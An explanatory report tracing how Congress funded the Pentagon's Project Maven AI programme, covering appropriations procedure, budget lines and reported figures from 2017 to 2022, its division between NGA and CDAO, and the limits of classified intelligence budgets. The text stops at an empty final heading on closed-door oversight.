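# How Congress Funded Project Maven: House Defense Appropriators, the Move to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Maven Smart System

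## What Project Maven is and how Congress pays for it

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense programme that applies commercial artificial intelligence to military intelligence, at first to drone video. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded it on April 26, 2017. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform used across the US military, and other parts of the Pentagon have taken over its management from the office that started it. Congress pays for it mainly through the yearly defense spending bill. The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense (here the House Defense Subcommittee) drafts the House version of that bill.

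### The 2017 memo

Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Incoming data included millions of hours of video, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, published in summer 2017. Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan told an intelligence conference that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, as Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) recounts.

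Work responded with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Project Maven's official name is the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Work told the team to start with video from tactical and mid-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). It had to organise the labelling of data, obtain algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms would handle "object detection, classification, and alerts", meaning they would find something in the frame, sort it into a category, and flag it to an analyst. That first list did not include tracking an object from frame to frame. Work left more advanced computer vision to later sprints.

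The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence ran the project. Shanahan, that office's director for warfighter support, led the team, and Marine Corps Col. Drew Cukor was its chief. The team reported directly to Work and updated him monthly. It had six members at the start, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its technology was soon in use against ISIS. In a Department of Defense account, Cukor said the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said there that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

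The memo contains no dollar figure. A deputy secretary can create an office and assign people to it, but the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit money for a stated purpose, and only Congress can pass one.

### One fiscal year, from request to law

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the usual appropriations sequence in its *Defense Primer* (2024). Fiscal 2019 is a good example because every step happened in order and on time, which is rare. The vote dates come from the service's report *FY2019 Defense Appropriations Act (P.L. 115-245)*.

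1. In February 2018 the President sent Congress the budget request. This is a proposal, and agencies cannot spend it.
2. On June 7 the House Defense Subcommittee held its markup, the meeting at which members amend and approve a draft bill. By then a subcommittee has normally held hearings with Pentagon leaders and collected requests from other members of Congress.
3. The full committee came next. A draft of its report dates from June 13, and the final version, the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2019* (2018), from June 20. A committee report explains the bill, gives agencies instructions and lists amounts line by line. The House passed the bill on June 28, by 359 votes to 49.
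4. The Senate worked on its own version in parallel. Its report, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2019* (2018), carries the date June 28, and the Senate passed its bill on August 23, by 85 to 7.
5. Negotiators from both chambers then settled the differences. On September 13 they filed the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 6157, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2019* (2018), together with a joint explanatory statement. That statement does for the final agreement what a committee report does for one chamber's bill, so its tables hold the final amount for each line.
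6. The Senate approved the agreement on September 18 and the House on September 26. President Trump signed it on September 28, three days before the fiscal year began.

The House Defense Subcommittee prepares the bill and the report at the start of this sequence, and its members are usually among the negotiators at the end. In between, House members can offer floor amendments to the bill but cannot directly amend the report. This matters for a programme of Maven's size because its funding figure is in a table that accompanies the bill, not in the bill's text.

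Appropriators can rework a budget request extensively without changing its total much. The House's fiscal 2019 bill nearly matched the request in total, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 Defense Appropriations Bill*, the House had added more than $10 billion across dozens of programmes and paid for it with hundreds of cuts elsewhere.

### Authorization is not appropriation

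Congress passes a second defense law each year, the National Defense Authorization Act, which comes from the Armed Services Committees. It sets policy and recommends amounts but provides no money, though reporters often mistake its figures for funding. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act calls it "a fairly reliable indicator" of how Congress will feel about later appropriations for particular programmes.

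One article about Maven shows this confusion. On August 15, 2018, Sludge's *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* reported that the year's authorization act had increased Maven's funding from $16 million to $93.1 million. Congress had not yet appropriated any money for fiscal 2019. The House had passed its spending bill, but the Senate had not, and the President would not sign it for another six weeks. The authorization act permitted and recommended the $93.1 million, but the appropriators would decide whether Maven got it.

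### Where a programme sits in the budget

A budget line is a row in the budget tables with its own amount. In the research and development budget, where most of Maven's public money appears, each row is called a program element. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2020), Title IV of the spending act provides research money in a few large accounts, one each for services such as the Army and Navy and one "Defense-wide" account for most other Pentagon bodies. Each account contains dozens of program elements, which specify money for particular activities. The Pentagon lists its funding requests for these elements in a yearly document called the R-1.

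Maven began in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, whose research money comes from the Defense-wide account. That account held $35.2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research spending, so a budget line of about $100 million is easy to overlook. Program elements also carry a code for the kind of work they fund, from 6.1 for basic research to 6.8 for software pilots. The Pentagon added the 6.8 category with its fiscal 2021 request.

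A program element in these tables can hold more than one project. In 2018, Sludge described Maven as the major item in its new budget line, which implies that the line also funded something else. The amount for an element is therefore the most Maven could have received from it, and Maven's exact share is known only where a budget document breaks that amount down.

Agencies can move money after Congress has appropriated it. In budget law, a transfer shifts funds from one account to another and requires Congress's authority, while a reprogramming shifts funds within an account. People also call Maven's move to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's imagery and mapping agency, a "transfer", but that was a change of management. It changed who requests future funding and did not necessarily move money Congress had already provided.

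Obligations and contract ceilings also often appear in news about Maven. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed order. A contract ceiling is the most the government may order under a contract, and it is neither an appropriation nor an amount spent. A company can receive only a small part of a very high ceiling.

### Stopgaps and programmes of record

When the fiscal year begins in October without a spending law, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running for a set period, generally at the previous year's rate. The Pentagon has operated under one in all but four of the last 49 fiscal years, according to *Defense Budget* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Fiscal 2019 was one of the four exceptions. Continuing resolutions covered the first seven months of fiscal 2017, and Work signed the Maven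 memo near the end of that period. They also covered more than five months of fiscal 2018.

A continuing resolution normally bars "new starts", meaning activities that had no funding the year before. It also keeps each account at the previous year's rate. In 2019 Congressional Research Service analysts gave the example of an Air Force rescue helicopter moving from development into production. The Air Force wanted about $200 million less for research and over $200 million more for procurement. Under a continuing resolution, it would have had spare research money that it could not use to buy helicopters unless Congress passed a specific exception.

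The restriction affects a programme like Maven less while its money stays inside one account, because the Pentagon divides an account's stopgap funds among projects. It affects a new budget line or activity more, because neither has previous-year funding to continue.

How much harm this does is less clear than Pentagon leaders suggest. Of 74 acquisition programmes GAO surveyed, 36 reported schedule effects such as late contracts, and 33 reported little or no effect. The sample was not representative.

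The other way to escape year-by-year uncertainty is to become a programme of record, an effort with approved requirements and its own planned place in future budgets. A Defense Acquisition University definition, quoted by a RallyPoint forum user in *Rare Birds an Osprey for the Arctic*, ties the term to funding across the Future Years Defense Program. This is the Pentagon's internal plan of forces and resources, which covers the current budget year and four more, according to AcqNotes' *Future Years Defense Program (FYDP)*. Inclusion in the plan shows what the Pentagon intends to fund, but Congress still has to appropriate the money every year.

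Maven began without this status, as an experiment with a time limit. In his memo, Work told the team to integrate its algorithms into other people's programmes of record. Cukor said that rapid acquisition authorities gave the team about 36 months to explore how best to work with industry. Maven's managers had to win money for it one budget at a time.

### One subcommittee, two kinds of budget

The House Defense Subcommittee's jurisdiction covers the military services, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the defense agencies, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The same small group of members therefore funded Maven when a Pentagon office ran it and when part of it moved to NGA, which is both a defense agency and a member of the intelligence community.

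The government publishes little about intelligence spending beyond the totals for two programs: the National Intelligence Program, which covers needs that span the government, and the Military Intelligence Program, which covers the armed forces' own operational needs. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $81.9 billion for the first and $33.6 billion for the second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on intelligence budgets. NGA draws on both programs, but the government does not release a total for each agency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024) notes. The detailed justifications for the national program are classified, and the appropriators put most of their line-by-line decisions on intelligence in classified annexes to their reports. An agency can therefore receive money from Congress without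 appearing in the public tables.

### Google's withdrawal

Most people who have heard of Maven know it through Google. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google said it was supplying open-source machine-learning software that flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. Reports put the contract's value at about $9 million. The Intercept later published internal emails in which Google's sales staff expected such work to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year.

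In April The New York Times published a letter that more than 3,000 Google employees had signed, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". Some employees resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. On June 7 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later took on a larger role, and Business Insider reported in December 2019 that it had taken over Google's part of the work.

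The House Defense Subcommittee also marked up its fiscal 2019 spending bill on June 7, so the dispute overlapped with work on the bill. The public documents in which appropriators could have commented on the dispute were that year's House and Senate Appropriations Committee reports and the joint explanatory statement of September. Whether any of them mentions it is unconfirmed. The overlap in dates is not evidence of why Congress gave Maven any particular amount.

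## Budget lines: what Congress gave Maven from 2017 to 2022

Maven's public money appeared in four budget lines in five years. It started in a small support line for the office of the under secretary for intelligence (fiscal 2017 and 2018), moved to a line for intelligence innovation (2019), got its own line (2020) and then moved to a new kind of line for software (2021). The record is clearest for 2018, when the Pentagon asked for about $30 million for Maven and Congress provided about $130 million. For most other years, the Pentagon's request is easier to establish than the amount Congress provided.

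### The support line, 2017 and 2018

Before Maven, program element 0605200D8Z, "General Support to OUSD(I)", received $1.686 million in fiscal 2016, and the Pentagon had planned about $2 million a year for it after that. In May 2017, a month after Work signed his memo, the Pentagon asked Congress for much more in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), the form it uses to explain a single research line. It requested an extra $8.5 million for 2017, with the fiscal year already under way, and added $30 million for 2018. After two small cuts, the 2018 request for the line was $31.451 million.

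Three projects shared that sum. One was for unspecified "sensitive activities" ($812,000) and another for a personnel system for civilian intelligence staff ($289,000). Maven was part of the third, for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance operations ($30.35 million). That project had cost $350,000 in 2016, so Maven's part of the 2018 request was at most $30 million. The Pentagon wrote that the increase was "primarily" for the new team, so a little of it may have gone elsewhere. The money was for developing algorithms, building data-labelling tools, and buying graphics processors to train neural networks.

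The exhibit also included forecasts for the line through 2022. The total was to fall to $1.693 million in 2019, and the surveillance project to $350,000, its level before Maven. As of May 2017, the Pentagon's public plan for this line therefore included no Maven money after 2018.

Whether Congress granted the extra $8.5 million for 2017 is unconfirmed. The exhibit's 2017 column includes it, for a line total of $10.374 million, but that column shows the President's request at the time.

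### How $31 million became $131 million

The House Defense Subcommittee acted on the 2018 request in June 2017. Its chair, Kay Granger, submitted the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2018* (2017), which became House Report 115-219. The committee recommended $20.698 billion for the Defense-wide research account, $207 million more than the request. The committee's figure for Maven's line was not found. Its comments on the account cover subjects such as reclaimed refrigerants and advanced materials, and do not mention Maven. Elsewhere in the report, members complained that the year's budget exhibits were late and "riddled with mistakes".

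The final appropriations law for fiscal 2018 came almost halfway through the fiscal year. The House approved it on March 22, 2018, by 256 votes to 167. The Senate followed on March 23, by 65 to 32, and the President signed it the same day. According to a clerk's note in the House Appropriations Committee's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2018* (2018), the two chambers had traded amendments instead of holding a formal conference, so there was technically no joint explanatory statement. The chair of the full House committee, Rodney Frelinghuysen, filed an explanatory statement, and section 4 of the act gave it the same effect as a joint one.

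Maven's entry is in the defense part of that statement, U.S. Congress' *Division C* (2018). Congress more than quadrupled line 151, the support line, from $31.451 million to $131.451 million. The only explanation listed is "Program increase - Project Maven", for $100 million. Congress made the increase in the same month that Gizmodo revealed Google's role in the project.

The money came with conditions:

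- The Pentagon could use each increase in the tables only for the purpose named beside it, so the $100 million had to go to Maven.
- Congress made "Project Maven and its activities to date" a congressional special interest item. Normally the Pentagon could shift up to $10 million out of a research line of this size without asking. For a special interest item, it needs Congress's approval before any decrease.
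- The intelligence under secretary had 30 days to send the defense committees a spending plan for Maven.
- Three Pentagon offices had 90 days to produce a framework for artificial intelligence across the department. It had to list every formal AI, machine-learning and big-data activity, with the money enacted for 2018, the money requested for 2019 and the cost of completing the first phases. It also had to rank these activities by cost and impact.

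The last of these suggests that appropriators were unsure how Maven fitted with the Pentagon's other AI work. In the same tables, they also added $25 million for "smarter machine learning" in a different budget line.

Neither the table nor the paragraph on Maven shows which chamber proposed the $100 million. The final agreement put $22.011 billion into the Defense-wide research account, $1.3 billion more than the House committee had recommended in June, so negotiators had much more money to allocate. The increase could have started in the House, in the Senate or in the final talks. We can safely credit the two appropriations committees together, but no good evidence supports crediting the House Defense Subcommittee alone.

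On April 23, 2018, the Pentagon's comptroller, David Norquist, sent Granger the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2018), the baseline against which Congress tracks later movements of money. It confirms the $100 million for Maven and subtracts $61,000 from the budget line as the line's share of a general cut. It also adds $30 million from a separate law on missile defeat and "defense enhancements", bringing the line to $161.39 million. The document does not give a purpose for that $30 million, so it should not be counted as Maven funding.

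The Defense-wide research money in this baseline covers fiscal 2018 and 2019, so the Pentagon could commit Maven's $100 million as late as September 2019. Some of it may have paid for 2019 work, which makes comparisons between the two years less exact than they appear in the budget tables.

### Three figures that do not match

Reporters have put Maven's early budget at $131 million, $16 million and $70 million.

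In *Omnibus hands $100M increase to Pentagon's artificial-intelligence 'pathfinder'*, Doubleday (2018) reported for the trade publication Inside Defense that Congress had funded Maven "to the tune of $131 million" against a request of $31 million. These figures are nearly right, but they are totals for the whole budget line. Other work accounted for $1.451 million of the request, so Maven's share of the $131 million was at most $130 million.

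Sludge reported a "huge boost" in Maven's authorization, from $16 million in 2018 to $93.1 million in 2019. The 2018 authorization act became law in December 2017, three months before appropriators added their $100 million, so the $16 million could not include that increase. The timing does not explain why the figure was $16 million when the Pentagon had asked for $30 million. Sludge may have taken the budget line that carried Maven in 2019 and looked up the same line for 2018. That line held just under $19 million in 2018, with no sign of Maven in it. If so, the $16 million was never Maven's budget. The $93.1 million authorized for 2019 was more than a quarter below the roughly $130 million that Congress appropriated for 2018.

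The origin of the $70 million that writers often give as Maven's initial budget is unconfirmed, so the figure should not be quoted as an appropriation. The May 2017 exhibit supports $38.5 million over two years, with $8.5 million for 2017 and $30 million for 2018. It lists no operations or procurement money, and the space for other funding is marked "N/A". Adding the unexplained $30 million from the missile-defeat law would give $68.5 million, which is close to $70 million but may be a coincidence.

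### A year in the innovation line

In 2019 Maven's money came from program element 0305245D8Z, Intelligence Capabilities and Innovation. The Pentagon had created this line in 2018 by widening an older one for cyber intelligence. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) says the line was for rapid experiments with existing technology, in fields from signals intelligence to biometrics, and does not mention Maven. In it, the office requested $18.992 million for 2018 and forecast $19.427 million for 2019. Congress provided the full 2018 request before a small general cut.

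The $93.1 million that Sludge reported as authorized for 2019 is almost five times that forecast, and Maven's arrival is the obvious reason. We did not find the 2019 request, the House committee's figure or the enacted amount, and each may differ from the authorized amount.

### A separate line in 2020

Maven got its own program element, 0307588D8Z, in the fiscal 2020 request. The Pentagon's stated reason was to "delineate funding designation and mission execution", in other words to make clearer which money was for Maven. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for the new line, dated February 2019, requested:

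- $221.235 million for research and development
- $20.825 million for operation and maintenance
- $8.206 million for procurement

The total is $250.266 million. All the research money was in the regular budget rather than the separate account for overseas wars, although the exhibit listed the campaign against ISIS as one of Maven's purposes.

Maven's funding grew partly because the project took on more work. The 2020 request added high-altitude aircraft and sensors that film wide areas at once to the drones named in Work's memo. It also covered captured enemy material, acoustic intelligence, infrared data from satellites and publicly available information. The algorithms were now supposed to track objects as well as detect and classify them, and eventually to run on the aircraft's own sensors. The Pentagon also wanted to build AI infrastructure that other missions could use.

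The public exhibit gives little detail for a request of this size and does not show what the extra money would buy. It puts the whole $221 million under one project and one activity, with no split between categories such as data labelling, computing and contractors. It has headings for performance measures but no numerical targets. Under the heading "Money", the goal is to "reduce duplication of effort" and work at lower cost than before, in wording identical to the 2017 exhibit for the innovation line. Members of the House Defense Subcommittee may have had more detail in briefings or classified documents.

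A separate line makes Maven easier to follow, but the exhibit shows zero for 2018 and 2019 because the line did not exist in those years. Someone who looked up only this line would wrongly conclude that Maven's funding began in 2020.

The House committee's figure for 2020 and the enacted amount are not found.

### The software pilot line, 2021 and 2022

In its fiscal 2021 request, the Pentagon moved Maven again, into the new budget category for software pilots. It normally uses research money to develop software, procurement money to buy it and operations money to run it. Under the pilot, it can pay for all three from one research line. The usual separation is awkward for a programme like Maven, whose engineers keep retraining and updating software that is already in use.

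The 2021 request was about $250 million, roughly the same as the full 2020 request of $250.266 million. The full 2020 figure is a better comparison than the $221 million requested that year for research alone, because the 2021 pilot line could cover work that the Pentagon had earlier spread across three accounts.

The House proposed cutting $50 million from Maven in its authorization bill, about a fifth of the request, but House and Senate negotiators rejected the cut. Appropriators decided the actual funding, and they explained the House's 2021 spending bill in House Report 116-453. It is unconfirmed whether they also cut Maven, on what ground, and how much was enacted. They may not have followed the authorization negotiators, since they had gone far beyond the Pentagon's request in 2018.

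The record for 2022 is even weaker, because the request, the figure in House Report 117-88 and the amount in the final statement were not found.

In the table, "not found" means that the figure is unconfirmed. It does not mean zero.

| Fiscal year | Line | Request | House committee figure | Enacted figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0605200D8Z, general support | $10.374 million, including $8.5 million in additional funds | Not found | Not found | Office of the Secretary of Defense, May 2017 |
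| 2018 | 0605200D8Z, general support | $31.451 million, of which up to $30 million for Maven | Not found | $131.451 million, including a $100 million increase for Maven | U.S. Congress, March 2018 |
| 2019 | 0305245D8Z, intelligence innovation | Not found | Not found | Not found (Sludge reported an authorization of $93.1 million) | Office of the Secretary of Defense, February 2019, for the line |
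| 2020 | 0307588D8Z, Maven's own line | $250.266 million, of which $221.235 million for research | Not found | Not found | Office of the Secretary of Defense, February 2019 |
| 2021 | Software pilot line | About $250 million | Not found | Not found | Fiscal 2021 budget request |
| 2022 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The 2018 enacted figure leaves out the general cut and the unexplained $30 million, both of which were in addition to the $100 million decision.

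### Forecasts and later requests

Each R-2 exhibit includes funding forecasts for the four years after the budget year the Pentagon is requesting money for. Maven's forecasts were badly wrong, and always too low.

In May 2017 the Pentagon expected to need $1.705 million in 2020 for the general support line and $19.528 million for the innovation line, totaling about $21 million. These two lines funded Maven before it had its own. The Pentagon's actual 2020 request was $250 million for Maven alone.

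The February 2019 exhibit repeated the pattern. The Office of the Secretary of Defense requested $221 million for 2020 but forecast $45.261 million in research money for 2021 and roughly the same each year through 2024. It expected operations money to fall to $5 million a year and procurement money to zero. The 2021 forecast therefore totaled about $50 million across the three accounts. A year later, the Pentagon requested five times that amount for 2021.

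One possible reason is that officials expected Maven to shrink. Cukor's exploratory period of about 36 months would have ended around April 2020, and the 2020 exhibit describes Maven as a way to put commercial AI into existing programmes of record. If the military services had taken over the algorithms and paid for them from their own budgets, a small central team might have needed only $45 million a year. Alternatively, planners may have entered a low placeholder because they had not yet decided where Maven would go. The nearly identical amounts for 2021 through 2024 fit this second explanation a little better, since a handover would probably have happened in stages, but the exhibits do not show which is correct.

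Either way, the forecasts are poor evidence of what Maven would cost. But they show that as late as February 2019 the Pentagon had not set aside money to keep the programme at its current size, as it would have for a programme of record. To stay at $250 million in 2021, Maven's managers had to find about $200 million that was not in the previous year's plan.

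## Transfer: how Maven was divided between NGA and the Pentagon's AI office

By early 2022 Maven was nearly five years old, and its managers still had to secure funding for it in each budget. The Biden administration's fiscal 2023 request, which reached Congress that March, proposed moving most of the programme permanently to NGA. In the division that followed, NGA took the imagery work and the Pentagon's new AI office took other parts. The intelligence under secretary's office, which had run the whole programme, kept an oversight role.

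### What each office received

Vice Adm. Robert Sharp, NGA's outgoing director, announced the change on April 25, 2022, at a conference in Denver. Under the request, NGA would gain operational control of Maven's "GEOINT AI services and capabilities". GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, comes from satellite images, aerial video and other data tied to a location. The services and capabilities Sharp listed were labelled data, AI algorithms, test and evaluation capabilities, and "the platform", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022).

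It is unclear which platform Sharp meant. C4ISRNet's report on the speech described an Army test in which a Gray Eagle drone carried a "Maven Smart System and Algorithmic Inference Platform". He could have meant the Maven Smart System, the Algorithmic Inference Platform or the computing infrastructure behind them, so the announcement is weak evidence about who controlled the Maven Smart System from 2023.

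Maven also included tools that had little to do with imagery, such as those for processing text, captured enemy material and publicly available information. In April 2022, Federal News Network reported that it was unclear what would happen to them. By October, the Pentagon was moving portions of Maven to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), as Demarest reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022). Martell, the office's first head, testified in *Statement for the Record* (2023) that the deputy defense secretary had created it in February 2022 from previously separate organisations.

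CDAO received the parts of Maven that did not involve geospatial intelligence, according to C4ISRNet's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*, from May 2023. These probably included the text and captured-material tools, but a full list is unconfirmed.

The same month, DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate 'Maven' AI capabilities into workflows* reported that oversight of Maven had "moved" to the intelligence under secretary's office. That office had run Maven since 2017, so it would be more accurate to say that oversight stayed there when daily management left. There is no sign that much of Maven's money stayed too. The size of the office's general support line in 2023 doesn't show where that money went, because Maven had left the line in 2019. The line held $131 million in 2018. In 2023 it held $6.1 million after Congress acted, according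 to the Department of Defense's *MIP Omnibus 2023* (2023), a request to move intelligence money between programmes. The Pentagon wanted to add $5 million to the line that year for research into polygraphs and similar tests.

### The reasons officials gave

Mark Munsell, a senior technology official at NGA, gave most of the public explanation. He told reporters that most of Maven's lines of effort involved geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), and that NGA had supplied companies with data for their algorithms from the start. He said it made sense to find "a GEOINT home" for what Maven had built.

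NGA also had its own computer-vision projects, and Sharp wanted the two efforts "under one roof". Munsell hoped to avoid duplicate work. He told Federal News Network that if one team had an algorithm that found certain objects in a certain kind of terrain, NGA could offer it to everyone else who needed it. The agency's imagery experts, some with 30 years' experience, would judge how useful each tool was.

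These are reasonable arguments for moving the imagery work, and they explain why NGA would not want the rest of Maven. But they come mainly from the agency that gained the programme, and neither Sharp nor Munsell gave a figure for the savings.

The move also changed the Pentagon's plans. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon had earlier expected Maven's own budget line to shrink to $122 million by fiscal 2025, presumably because the military services would begin fielding its algorithms themselves. Under the 2023 request, a central agency would keep developing the algorithms instead.

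Congress had not yet agreed to any of this when Sharp spoke. The day after the announcement, Ronald Moultrie, the intelligence under secretary, said the Pentagon was still "working with Congress to make sure that they are satisfied".

### How a stopgap law delayed the move

NGA expected to take over on October 1, 2022, the first day of fiscal 2023. Munsell told Defense One that the agency was hiring people, choosing leaders and setting up a programme office (*NGA Will Take Over Pentagon's Flagship AI Program*, 2022). It also had to work out how to take over Maven's contracts. He promised that the work would not pause.

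Congress did not pass a spending bill in time, so in September it passed a continuing resolution that kept funding flat until mid-December. On October 25 Margaret Palmieri, CDAO's deputy chief, told an electronic-warfare symposium that this was "really the one thing that has prevented the whole transition".

Demarest explained that the resolution kept initiatives such as Maven's move from getting funding. The exact obstacle is less clear, but the bar on new starts is a likelier cause than the cap on each account. Maven had 2022 funding in its old Office of the Secretary of Defense line, 0308588D8Z, but the offices about to take it over may have had no 2022 funding for the same work. The cap by itself would not have stopped the Pentagon from moving money between Maven's old line and CDAO's lines, because they were all in the same Defense-wide research account.

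Palmieri worked for one of those offices and may not have mentioned every delay. Still, the dates support her account. Congress passed the full-year law in December 2022, and the agency took charge of Maven's geospatial work in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. C4ISRNet also blamed the long budget cycle for NGA's late start.

The delay was therefore about three months. It probably did little harm to the algorithms, because the under secretary's office could keep running Maven on level funding. The delay mainly hurt the reorganisation, since NGA and CDAO had to plan around a date that Congress controlled.

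### What House appropriators did

*House Report 117-388*, dated June 24, 2022, accompanied the House Defense Subcommittee's bill for fiscal 2023. In it, the House Appropriations Committee recommended $32.6 billion for the Defense-wide research account, $522 million more than the request. The committee's comments on that account cover topics including drug ingredients, carbon capture, a mobile nuclear reactor and Chinese plastics, but do not mention Maven.

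The committee's figure for Maven's old budget line is unconfirmed, as is any change to it in the final explanatory statement of December 2022. If the money moved with the programme, the line should have dropped to zero or close to it. Checking whether it did would be the simplest public test of the transfer.

The committee's silence on the Maven transfer is hard to interpret. It may mean that members had no objection, since they questioned how the Pentagon arranged its budget elsewhere in the same report. They moved $11.3 million for an Air Force tanker into a separate program element "for greater transparency", and they told the Space Force that it lacked a credible five-year budget.

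But Maven was moving into a classified budget, and the House committee put its changes to classified programmes in a classified annex. Under section 8006 of the bill, the Pentagon had to follow the tables in that annex as if they were part of the act. The committee could have approved the transfer, cut its funding or attached conditions, all with legal force and without any public record.

Congress as a whole did not block the move, since NGA took over within weeks of the final law, but that is weak evidence of what the House subcommittee wanted. The House bill matched the President's request at $752.4 billion, and the final act provided $788.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2023*. Negotiators had $36 billion more to allocate, so they could have changed many budget lines after the House committee finished its work.

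The next year's review began just after NGA took over. Between February and April 2023 the subcommittee held six hearings and seven classified sessions, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023). In the opening pages of that report, members complained that the Pentagon often ignored or underused AI in its business operations and recommended cutting $1.1 billion from its civilian workforce, partly because software could replace manual work. These passages show general support for AI but don't record a decision about Maven. The committee filed the final version, House Report 118-121, on June 27, 2023. How the committee handled Maven's funding for 2024 and 2025 is unconfirmed.

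The best public evidence of Congress's view is second-hand. In November 2023 Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, Sharp's successor, said he would like Maven to help decide which satellites photograph what, a job NGA calls "collection orchestration". But he said he had to avoid getting ahead of Congress, which for now "just wants us to be the best Maven for the targeting function" (Defense Daily, 2023). Whitworth did not name a committee, but his remark suggests that somebody in Congress had told NGA what Maven was for.

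### Becoming a programme of record

In May 2023 Maven was still not a formal programme, but NGA expected it to become one by the autumn. On November 2 the agency announced that "NGA Maven", its name for the part it had taken over, would become a programme of record on November 7.

NGA said this followed nine months of writing requirements and getting them approved, which would mean that work began shortly after the January takeover. The agency estimated that it had done more than two years' worth of work in that time.

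The key approval came from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior military body that checks whether a proposed system meets needs the services share. According to Defense Daily, when software has to meet requirements from more than one military department, its sponsor writes a Software Initial Capabilities Document, and the council must confirm that the document reflects joint needs before the programme can enter the software acquisition pathway. NGA said on November 1 that the council had approved Maven's document.

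The pathway is a Pentagon procedure for software that developers update continually, rather than equipment designed once and then manufactured. It suits Maven because the models need retraining as conditions change. For example, NGA did not usually train its models to recognise destroyed equipment until the war in Ukraine made that useful.

The software acquisition pathway is separate from the software pilot line that funded Maven from 2021. The pathway governs how managers set requirements and deliver updates, while the pilot governed what kind of money they could use. It is unconfirmed whether NGA Maven kept the pilot's funding flexibility.

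Congress still had to appropriate money for NGA Maven each year. Becoming a programme of record usually makes an effort easier to follow because it gets a lasting budget line. Maven's line was now inside an intelligence budget, so the programme became harder for the public to trace in the same year that it became more permanent.

### Following the money into 2024 and 2025

Maven's approximate budget was public before the move to NGA. Federal News Network reported that Maven received $230 million for fiscal 2021 and that the Pentagon requested $247 million for 2022. The 2021 amount was about $20 million below the request, a much smaller reduction than the $50 million cut in the House's authorization bill. The outlet could not give a figure for 2023 because the details of intelligence agencies' budgets are classified.

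CDAO's budget stayed at least partly public. The commercial site behind HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* lists Pentagon budget requests by line, and three of its entries for 2024 belong to the office:

- 0604123D8Z, for demonstration and validation (building and testing prototypes): $615.2 million
- 0604124D8Z, marked "MIP" for the Military Intelligence Program: $34.4 million, in HigherGov's listing
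- 0606135D8Z, for management support: $17.2 million, in HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*

Together, these requests come to $666.8 million. They cover the office's data and AI work across the whole department, so the total is not a Maven budget.

If CDAO's share of Maven is in one of these lines, the second seems the best guess, because Maven came from an intelligence office. At $34.4 million, that line was about 14% as large as Maven's last public request, a plausible size for the smaller part of a divided programme. But this guess is based on little more than the line's name and size, and CDAO could have paid for Maven work from the much larger first line.

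For 2025 the Pentagon requested only $371.8 million for that first line, according to HigherGov. The drop of $243 million is close to Maven's old yearly budget, but this is probably a coincidence, since NGA had taken over the imagery work two years earlier. The 2025 figure alone does not show which projects shrank or moved.

NGA's spending on Maven is far harder to trace, because the government publishes no total for the agency, let alone for Maven. The Department of Defense request from 2023 is typical of what outsiders can see. It lists $7.86 billion in the Defense-wide research account in a single row labelled "Classified Program". The Pentagon asked to add $6.2 million to that row for "classified efforts", with details to be sent separately. A programme of Maven's 2022 size would be about 3% of the row. If NGA's research money for Maven was there, it could have doubled or halved without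 outsiders noticing.

The public record shows that responsibility for Maven moved to NGA. The administration requested the change, Congress passed a full-year appropriations law, and NGA took over and built a formal programme. It is also safe to infer that NGA had money for Maven, because it reports millions of data labels and large volumes of detections for military users, which it could not have produced without funding. But nobody without access to the classified budget can say whether NGA received all the money that had paid for Maven's imagery work, or whether Congress gave it more or less than the under secretary's office would have had.

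### Oversight behind closed doors

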